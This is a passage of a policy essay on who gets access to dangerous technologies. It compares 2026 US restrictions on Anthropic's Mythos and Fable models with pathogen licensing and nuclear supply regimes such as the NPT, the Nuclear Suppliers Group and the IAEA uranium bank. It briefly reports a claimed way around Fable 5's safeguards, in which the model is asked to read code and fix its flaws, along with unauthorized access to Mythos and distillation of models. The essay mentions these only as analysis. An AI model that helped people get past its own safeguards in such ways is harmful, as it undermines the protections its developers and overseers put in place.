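A government that can apply one rule to everyone may also bend it in its own favour, and the Mythos case suggests how. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, in addition to the roughly 50 organisations that already had it. The model's ability to exploit flaws had raised security concerns, but officials also believed Anthropic was short of computing power and worried that new users would limit the government's own access. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, was already a user.

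If the report is accurate, the government was competing for a scarce resource with the companies whose applications it was judging. The shortage may have been real, and there are good reasons to put national defence ahead of, say, a retailer's payment system. But tighter security would not have improved the 70 companies' chances, because part of the objection was that they would use the model at all. The refusal delayed wider access until the expansion in June. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government and others beforehand, but did not explain what had changed officials' minds.

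The pathogen rules also favour the state, but more mildly. eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* exempts government agencies and accredited public universities from the security check on the organisation and its owners, which private universities must pass. Staff at both public and private institutions still need individual clearance, so the practical difference is probably small, and it makes little sense for a government to investigate who owns its health department. But the exemption covers the whole public sector, including agencies with poor security records.

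Favouring incumbents requires less intent. In 2024 the Select Agent Program approved seven new registrations and allowed already registered laboratories to add 126 new lines of work. The gap partly reflects low demand, as only three organisations applied that year. It is also consistent with entry taking years and existing holders already having the locks, the cleared staff and someone who knows the forms. Governments can use the same rules to favour political allies, by leaving the criteria vague enough that officials can always find a reason to approve them. They can also exclude resident foreigners openly, as the June order did.

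### The conditions for equal access

Published criteria are the easiest condition to meet, but they do little to equalise access on their own. They need to cover what applicants will do and how safely they will do it, so that a newcomer can qualify without the reputation or connections of an established institution. They also need to apply to public bodies. If the government needs priority, the legislature can grant it openly, for instance by reserving 20% of a model's computing capacity for national defence. Everyone else, including other ministries, would then apply for the rest under the same criteria.

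It matters more than clear criteria that the office granting licences has no interest in using the technology itself. An official who answers to an intelligence agency has a reason to keep other users out, however clear the rules are. Appeals should likewise go to a court or tribunal that neither uses the technology nor made the first decision. Independent appeals can improve even a badly drafted rule, because each successful challenge shows officials where they went wrong.

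Deadlines for access decisions matter more for AI than for pathogens. Anthrax will be much the same after a laboratory has waited five years for permission to study it, but a water company that waits that long for an AI model will receive something obsolete, and attackers will have had better models for most of that time. One remedy is to grant provisional access through an API after a fixed period unless officials have given a reason to refuse. Officials could revoke this access immediately if they later found a problem.

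Of these conditions, governments are most likely to neglect help with the cost. Suppose that keeping a model secure costs every user $200,000 a year. That is 0.001% of annual revenue for a bank with $20bn, but 10% for a water company with $2m. A security requirement that the bank could easily afford would therefore shut the water company out. If the government limited the water company's share to 1% of its revenue, the company would pay $20,000 and the taxpayer $180,000. Supporting a thousand such companies would cost $180m a year. A shared service, in which one secure operator runs the model for all of them, would probably be much cheaper. A national government can pay for either because it can tax the bank as well as license it.

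## Why equal treatment stops at the border: frontier AI in 2026

The third step of the argument is that a government's authority and duties largely stop at the border. For example, the US government can license a water company in Ohio to use an American AI model, hear its appeal and help it with the cost. It owes none of this to a water company in Ontario, even if that company runs the same pumps with the same flaws in their control software. American decisions in 2026 about which foreigners could use frontier models are a good test of this claim.

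### What the law owes to foreigners

When an American company needs an export licence, it applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The foreign customer is not a party to the application. If BIS refuses, the exporter can appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies in court. A litigant therefore needs a narrower argument, such as that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Most foreign customers cannot use the constitutional argument, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution.

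Officials judge applications by their effect on American security and foreign policy. They may be persuaded by a hospital's need, but the hospital has no right to approval. The export control laws of the European Union and China also leave the decision to the exporting side's authorities.

BIS can even impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, called an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule. A buyer may not learn of the letter until after the delivery fails to arrive.

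World trade law looks more promising because it contains a rule of equal treatment. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires a government that gives an advantage to goods bound for one member to give it to like goods bound for every other member, and generally prohibits export bans. But Article XXI allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, in matters such as nuclear materials, military supplies and international emergencies.

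The United States maintains that each government is the sole judge of its own security. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel disagreed, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. The panel held that it could check whether there was an emergency and whether the restrictions were plausibly connected to it, and then accepted Russia's defence. Panels in 2022 rejected an American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, but the United States appealed to the organisation's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. An excluded country could therefore win before a panel but get no remedy if the other government appealed.

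GATT also may not cover an AI model that people use over the internet, since the agreement concerns goods. The parallel agreement on services has its own security exception, and the agreement mainly protects foreign companies that sell services rather than buyers, such as a hospital that wants to use Mythos.

### Invitations in the spring

No export control applied to Anthropic's models in the spring of 2026, so foreign governments had to deal with the company, which had chosen its own partners for Project Glasswing. Britain got early access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its evaluation of the Mythos preview in April. The preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Most European agencies had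 no such access, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent months in talks. AISI's staff and facilities for this kind of testing may have helped it get access as much as Britain's alliance with the United States did.

Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that around the start of June, Australia's national security agencies and critical infrastructure defenders also got access to the preview. But wider access worried people who wanted to keep the model from criminals and spies. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already investigating how a small group in a private online forum had apparently got into Mythos.

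On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a way for the US government to see the most capable models early. The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

1. Officials develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
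3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing and that nobody gains a right enforceable in court. A foreign government that wanted to become a trusted partner would therefore have no published threshold to consult and no legal claim.

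The same order treats poorer users inside the United States differently, directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves the funding unclear. No American official has instructions to help a rural hospital in Ontario or Kenya, though it has the same problem as one in Montana.

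### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

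The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, such as those on temporary work visas, but not permanent residents, whom export rules treat as Americans. Some of Anthropic's own staff lost access to the company's models. Americans also lost access, because the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence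 for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines a further doubt, whether using a model counts as an export at all. A deemed export to a foreigner inside the country requires someone to "release" the technology or its source code, and in 2016 BIS said that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user gets answers to questions without seeing the model's code or trained parameters. For similar reasons, BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

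The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country explicitly exclude that version. If this reasoning is right, officials had no power under these rules to cut off the engineer in Seattle.

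Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court settled the question, so officials can try the same legal theory again.

#### Competing accounts of the motive

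According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 but not from GPT-5.5 would have protected very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the problem as small.

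The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) gives a more serious reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. That would explain why Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, and it might explain the order's breadth, since a spy could use an account in an allied country such as Australia. Just Security mentions speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Officials may have had several motives, since these accounts are compatible with each other and with Leicht's view that officials gave little thought to allies.

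The procedure fits Leicht's view quite well. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Nobody therefore had to consult the State Department, which normally helps review export licence applications and is the department most likely to ask how a decision will affect Australia.

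#### Who lost access and who got it back

Information Age reported that Australia had lost its new access after two weeks. Australian agencies may have kept the older preview, because Lutnick's letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. But they lost Fable 5 and any chance of moving to Mythos 5 while the order lasted. ENISA, which was still negotiating, did not start testing Mythos 5 until September.

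On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement. Anthropic described the organisations it could readmit as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The table shows what this meant for five kinds of user, assuming that the first two already had Anthropic's permission to use Mythos 5.

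| User | Allowed by the 12 June letter | Available in practice, 13 June | Available on 27 June | Available on 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American staff of a chosen US operator | Both models | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both models |
| Foreign staff of the same operator | Neither without a licence | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both models |
| Ordinary US business, American staff | Fable 5 | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |
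| Allied government's cybersecurity agency | Neither without a licence | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |
| Hospital in Kenya | Neither without a licence | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |

As the second row shows, a Canadian could use Mythos 5 on 27 June if they worked for a chosen American utility, but not if they defended Canada's own power grid. Officials had initially sorted people by nationality, but the first exemptions depended on whether the user worked for an American organisation they trusted.

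Most of the publicly visible pressure on officials came from American industry. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the investor David Sacks, a Trump ally, warned against departing from the president's pro-innovation strategy. By then the White House had also asked OpenAI to delay a broad rollout of GPT-5.6. Foreign governments could do little more than try to persuade. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian soon after the directive, but according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, they did not discuss it.

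### Access as a security matter

RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, sees the June order as part of a longer process that scholars call securitisation. Officials describe an issue as so threatening that it justifies exceptional measures, and a smaller group then makes the decisions with less debate and disclosure. RUSI's analyst, Louise Marie Hurel, does not dispute that frontier models deserve attention from security officials, but she worries that these officials increasingly decide who may use a model, when and on what terms, without telling outsiders how they decide.

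Hurel expects access to fragment because each company and government sets its own tiers. She expects foreigners to be left out, which will push their governments towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones. And she expects the government to find it easier to get companies to do what it wants, because each has to negotiate alone. A common published standard would give a company something to cite when officials asked for special treatment. Hurel also objects to the phrase "trusted partner", since it can describe a political relationship without specifying what the partner may do with the model.

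For contrast, Hurel cites the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. Anyone can read what these powers are and when officials may use them, which would make the act a better basis for testing than an invitation from a company. But the act applies only to models that a developer puts on the European market. If a developer kept its strongest model out of Europe, the AI Office could do little to examine it, and European hospitals still wouldn't have it.

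Later American decisions mostly support Hurel's worry about secrecy. Over the summer CNBC reported that the companies' lists of partners would need explicit government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary. In August officials completed the framework that Trump's order had called for, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they would show the details only to participating companies. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Some secrecy is reasonable because a published test might help an attacker work out what the government fears most, but that does not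 justify hiding the rule on whether Australia may apply.

### Britain loses early testing and gets it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to Britain's AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 that month, but not to Mythos 5.1.

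Anthropic gave no public explanation. Bloomberg later reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models until American authorities judged them secure. The restriction can't have been complete from the start, because AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. AISI's expertise had not suddenly declined. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

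In October the US government reversed its position. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of the reversal and says that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change, and that he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

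This was a success for Britain, and public safety may benefit when a second capable institute tests a model. But few countries can offer an American president access to a king. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The press reported an agreement for Britain but did not mention one for ENISA or Australia.

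### Chips, rented computing and China

A country cut off from American models might try to build its own, but it would need advanced chips or a data centre that rents them out. On 19 November, a new BIS rule tightened access to both. The interim final rule took effect immediately, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

The rule on rented computing applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule makes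 no exception for data centres run by American companies. Companies already selling significant capacity to such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American one each order 1,000 chips for neighbouring data centres in Johor. The American company's supplier only has to file the reports, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to wait for a licence. American headquarters may well make a buyer easier to supervise, but the Malaysian company's order needs a licence even if the company proves that it has excellent controls.

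The risk of diversion explains this list better than alliance with the United States does. Thailand is a US treaty ally, and Singapore has joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Diversion risk is at least a reason that an impartial gatekeeper could also use.

In other respects the rule improves on the June directive. Officials published it with a numerical threshold and a stated reason, so a foreign company can work out what it needs to show. The rule also formally repealed the three-tier framework of January 2025, which helps Poland and other second-tier countries. But BIS can add countries to the new list, and its legal authority over rented computing is again uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had said its rules did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this power, but Congress has not passed the bill.

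China could create a similar problem for countries that rely on its models. The export bans that Business Standard mentioned have reportedly only been discussed in meetings, but the Chinese government already has a legal tool it could use. It keeps a list of technologies that need an export licence, and in 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including the technology behind personalised recommendations. That gave it a say in whether TikTok's owner could sell its algorithm to an American buyer. A ban on exporting new models would not remove the open-weight ones that people have already downloaded, but it would make the United States less unusual in controlling access.

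### How much need counted

Need influenced American decisions, but mainly inside the country. Officials readmitted operators of critical infrastructure first, and the June executive order singled out rural hospitals and small utilities for help. A fair gatekeeper might well have made similar choices. The foreign governments that got early access were close allies with capable agencies and good connections in Washington. The first Glasswing programme included no African organisations, which had weaker defences and probably more to gain.

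Competence and security could plausibly explain why allies got access in April, when AISI was an obvious choice. They explain September less convincingly, when the same institute reportedly lost early access and then regained it through lobbying. Being an ally evidently improved Britain's chances of access without giving it a right to access. On 12 June, alliance gave no protection at all, because an Australian official needed the same licence as a Russian one.

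Jurisdiction explains more of the pattern. Employees of a chosen American utility, whatever their nationality, regained access to Mythos 5 before any allied agency did. A chip buyer in Malaysia did not need a licence if its headquarters were in the United States. The company that went to court when the June order seemed unlawful was also American.

The directive is weaker evidence of a lasting policy than it first appears. The controls lasted 18 days, most Americans also lost the models during that time, and Fable 5 came back to users in Ohio and Kenya on the same morning. If officials did suspect that a Chinese group was using Mythos 5, the directive may have been a clumsy emergency recall, issued without a settled view about which foreigners should have such models. The unpublished framework and the decisions about Britain are harder to explain as an emergency response, but they all came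 from one administration within six months, and the next could treat allies more generously without changing the law.

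## Nuclear technology: a treaty right to access and its limits

If any dangerous technology has an international body that ensures equal access, it is probably nuclear technology. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties and recognises the right of all of them to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". A country that wants a reactor can cite this treaty, whereas a country that lost Fable 5 in June had none to cite against the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is responsible for helping the parties exercise their right, and it has owned a reserve of reactor fuel since 2019.

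### A single owner for the dangerous stages

The first plan was also the most ambitious. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how countries could use atomic energy without racing to build bombs. David Lilienthal chaired the committee's group of consultants, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, rejected the obvious solution of letting each country run its own plants and having inspectors check them.

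The consultants objected that inspectors would have to judge intentions. If countries may lawfully own enrichment plants to make fuel, finding one does not show that a country is building a bomb. A ban on national ownership would make any such plant a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and own the enrichment plants and the large reactors that make plutonium. National governments, universities and firms could do safer work under licence, such as treating cancer with radioactive isotopes, and the authority would supply them with diluted fuel that was hard to turn into a bomb. It would spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would gain no great lead over the rest.

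Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that the United States, then the only holder state, would lose nearly all of its advantage over a period of years. American knowledge, and to some extent American plants, would have to pass to the international agency. The consultants thought this acceptable because the monopoly was going to end anyway.

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. He kept the authority and its powers but wanted punishment for violators to be certain. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, he insisted that no country should be able to use a veto to escape punishment, and some delegates privately called this unrealistic. Under his proposal, the United States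 would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), quotes Gromyko's proposal to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. Controls could follow afterwards. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

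The commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the New York Herald Tribune article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the plan never took effect.

The Soviet Union also objected that an authority owning every important plant could decide how much atomic power the Soviet economy got, and it expected to be in a permanent minority on that authority. This was a reasonable worry about any monopoly supplier, although better voting rules might not have saved the plan. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet documents show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement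 was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

### What the treaty promises

By the 1960s several countries had both reactors and bombs, and it was too late to put nuclear technology under a single owner. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, instead divided states into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards under Article III. The five promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

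The first paragraph of Article IV protects each party's "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In the second, the parties commit to facilitating "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties that are able to help must also contribute to developing peaceful uses, with due consideration for the needs of poorer regions.

*The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) argues from the negotiating record that Article IV does not create a duty to supply, although it sounds as if it does. Several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to fuel technology and obligations to provide fuel, and the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States, which drafted the text jointly with the Soviet Union, said it would not override export controls or compel anyone to sell. Goodman spent 30 years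 in the US State Department, so he is defending a position he used to represent, but the rejected amendments are strong evidence. A Kenyan official can use Article IV to argue that a blanket refusal to cooperate is unlawful, but it does not help much in demanding a particular reactor from a particular country.

The text is less clear about enrichment. IDSA's *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’* points out that Article IV neither mentions a right to enrich uranium nor forbids enrichment. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), claims a right to the full national fuel cycle, from raw uranium to spent fuel. The American view is that the right is conditional. Goodman's own reading, which falls between the two, is that a country may enrich uranium if it keeps the plant under safeguards and does not seek weapons,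 but that nobody has to help it build the plant.

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which American and Soviet engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and release natural gas. These countries could not be allowed the devices themselves, because the devices could also be used as weapons. They were instead to receive the benefits through an international body in which they had adequate representation, without discrimination and at a price that excluded research costs. This is close to the solution for a country that cannot safely hold an AI model but could use its results. The arrangement was never tried. Digging with nuclear explosives proved dirty and uneconomic, and in 2000 the parties agreed to interpret Article V in light of the treaty banning all nuclear tests.

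### An agency that could have been a supplier

People who propose an AI agency modelled on the IAEA are usually thinking of its inspectors, but the IAEA's founders also wanted it to supply nuclear material. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, quoted in Arms Control Today (2015), President Eisenhower asked governments to contribute uranium from their stockpiles to a common bank. Experts would allocate it to peaceful uses, especially generating electricity in places that had little of it.

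The IAEA Statute, in force since 1957, authorises the agency to provide materials, services, equipment and facilities for peaceful uses, with due consideration for "under-developed areas" (Article III). A country applies for help with a specific project. Under Article XI, the Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states, must consider whether the project is useful and safe, whether the country could get the materials elsewhere, and how to distribute the agency's resources equitably. The country then agrees to safeguards, and the agency may not attach political conditions that the Statute does not allow.

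Article IX lets members make nuclear material available to the agency in whatever quantities "they deem advisable", but does not oblige them to contribute any. Once a member has made material available, it must deliver that material to another country when the agency tells it to. A state with nuclear material could thus consent in advance and lose its say over individual buyers.

The United States first offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. In 1959 the agency arranged for Japan to get about three tonnes of natural uranium from Canada, but few other customers followed. The United States was already signing agreements directly with dozens of governments, and a buyer could often get a reactor, fuel, training and credit from one exporter without waiting for the agency. Exporters also preferred direct deals because fuel contracts gave them influence.

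The agency's supply role survived mainly as technical cooperation. Goodman reports that its spending on this rose from $2.5m in 1968 to $156m in 2024, about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership can explain. The money pays for work such as radiotherapy and the release of sterile male insects to suppress the flies that carry sleeping sickness. The 2024 spending averages about $1m for each of the roughly 150 countries that receive help, less than many radiotherapy machines cost. Voluntary contributions provide most of the money for projects, and some projects that the agency considers worthwhile get none.

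The agency has also denied help to countries that broke the rules, but selectively. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the board stopped or limited 22 of the agency's 55 projects involving the country. The sanctions exempted help with medicine, food and farming. Iran had broken rules against hidden nuclear work, which justified denying it help with reactor engineering but not with treating cancer patients.

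### The exporters' club

Almost all nuclear trade takes place between governments and companies. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The group agreed its first guidelines in 1977. They are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export controls. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a change, but countries that only import nuclear goods have no vote.

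Since 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to a country without nuclear weapons unless it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. The NPT itself requires safeguards only on what the exporter sells. The extra requirement probably makes diversion harder, since a country under partial safeguards can use imported uranium in its power stations and keep its own for bombs.

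Enrichment and reprocessing have stricter rules. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can go into a bomb too. The members had promised since the 1970s to exercise restraint in selling either technology, and in 2011 they adopted a list of conditions:

1. The buyer is an NPT party in full compliance with its safeguards agreement.
2. It has an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or belongs to an approved regional arrangement.
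3. It has agreed not to use the plant for explosives or pass the technology on.
4. It meets the agreed standards of safety and physical protection.

These conditions are public, so a buyer can work towards them. But the guidelines also let suppliers weigh any other relevant factors "at their national discretion". A country could meet all four conditions and still be refused, with no right to reasons or an appeal. Under the guidelines, suppliers should also avoid, as far as practicable, transferring the design, as with the plant in New Mexico.

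In May 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, objected to "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" in its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). It asked the NPT's parties to reject any restriction on exchanges for peaceful use. Taken literally, this would include restrictions on supplying enrichment equipment to a government under investigation, and the movement presumably did not expect exporters to agree.

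Goodman answers that there is little empirical evidence that export controls infringe developing countries' rights. Nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to more than 30, and every region has research reactors. The controls have therefore not closed the market, but these figures do not count any governments that never asked because they expected to be refused. The controls also restrict enrichment most tightly, and the number of power stations does not measure access to that technology.

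Exporters can change their terms as well. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. In 1978 Congress required buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused and American deliveries ended, though France then supplied the fuel. Congress had good reason to pass the law, given what India had done with the Canadian reactor. But the episode suggested that a long contract with one country gives little assurance to a ministry planning a power station that will run for 60 years.

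### The exception for India

On 6 September 2008, after a campaign led by the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to place all its nuclear activities under safeguards. India had never joined the NPT, had tested weapons again in 1998 and was still making them. The exemption allowed the group's members to sell India reactors and fuel for the civilian facilities it had agreed to open to inspectors.

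In return, India separated its civilian and military programmes, placed 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, and promised to continue its moratorium on testing. It also promised not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. Supporters said this brought more Indian reactors under inspection than excluding India had. India also had a large and growing demand for electricity, and its reactors were running at about half capacity because it was short of uranium.

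Critics in Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tighter terms. Imported fuel could free India's own uranium for weapons, and India, which had not given up nuclear weapons, got much the same civilian trade as countries that had given them up in return for it. In 1995 the NPT's parties had agreed that new supply deals should require full safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement still complains about transfers to countries outside the treaty and calls for a complete ban on supplying those whose facilities are not under safeguards.

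Pakistan wanted a similar exemption and did not get one. Its record was worse, because the network of the engineer A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An impartial gatekeeper might therefore also have treated the two countries differently. Yet the group had not published general criteria under which countries outside the NPT could qualify. It made an exception for India, which had a large market and a powerful sponsor. The exception covers fuel and reactors but not enrichment technology, because the 2011 rules on enrichment still require NPT membership.

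### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Half a century after Eisenhower's speech, the idea of a bank returned in a smaller form. In 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for multinational control of the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, offered $50m for the bank if IAEA member states contributed another $100m.

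AsiaNews (2015) lists the other large contributions: $49m from the United States, up to $25m from the European Union, $10m each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5m from Norway. Kazakhstan also gave money and provides the site. The total was about $150m. In 2015 the IAEA expected this to cover the first ten years, but NucNet later reported that it would cover 20.

The IAEA keeps the uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The stock is 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that fuel factories convert into pellets. It fills sixty steel cylinders, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*. France's Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom won the supply contracts, and both had delivered by December 2019.

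Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20% uranium-235, and power stations usually need 3–5%. Nobody can make a bomb from it directly, but a country with its own centrifuges could enrich it further. Most of the work in enrichment goes into the early stages, when the operator has to separate the uranium-235 from a huge number of other atoms. Going from natural uranium to 4.5% takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, a typical weapons grade. Such a country could in theory turn the bank's whole stock into material for about a hundred bombs, so the conditions for a withdrawal are stricter than those for most kinds of aid.

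Suppose that a country's only supplier stops delivering fuel because of a quarrel over fishing rights. A withdrawal would go as follows:

1. The country establishes that exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a nuclear power plant.
2. It shows that it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way.
3. The IAEA's Director General checks that it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covering all its nuclear material, and complies with it.
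4. The country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
5. The IAEA sends the cylinders to a factory that makes the fuel.

The Director General decides whether the country meets criteria the board approved in advance. He keeps the board informed but, as the IAEA describes the procedure, the board does not vote on the request. The Astana Times reports that the board must also not be considering an issue about the country's safeguards. Governments on the board could therefore stop a withdrawal indirectly, but only by opening a safeguards matter.

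Donors thus consented once, when they paid for the stock. The United States could not stop a delivery merely because it disliked the buyer. Russia and China do have some influence, because the usual routes from Oskemen to a seaport run through one or the other. The IAEA has transit agreements with both.

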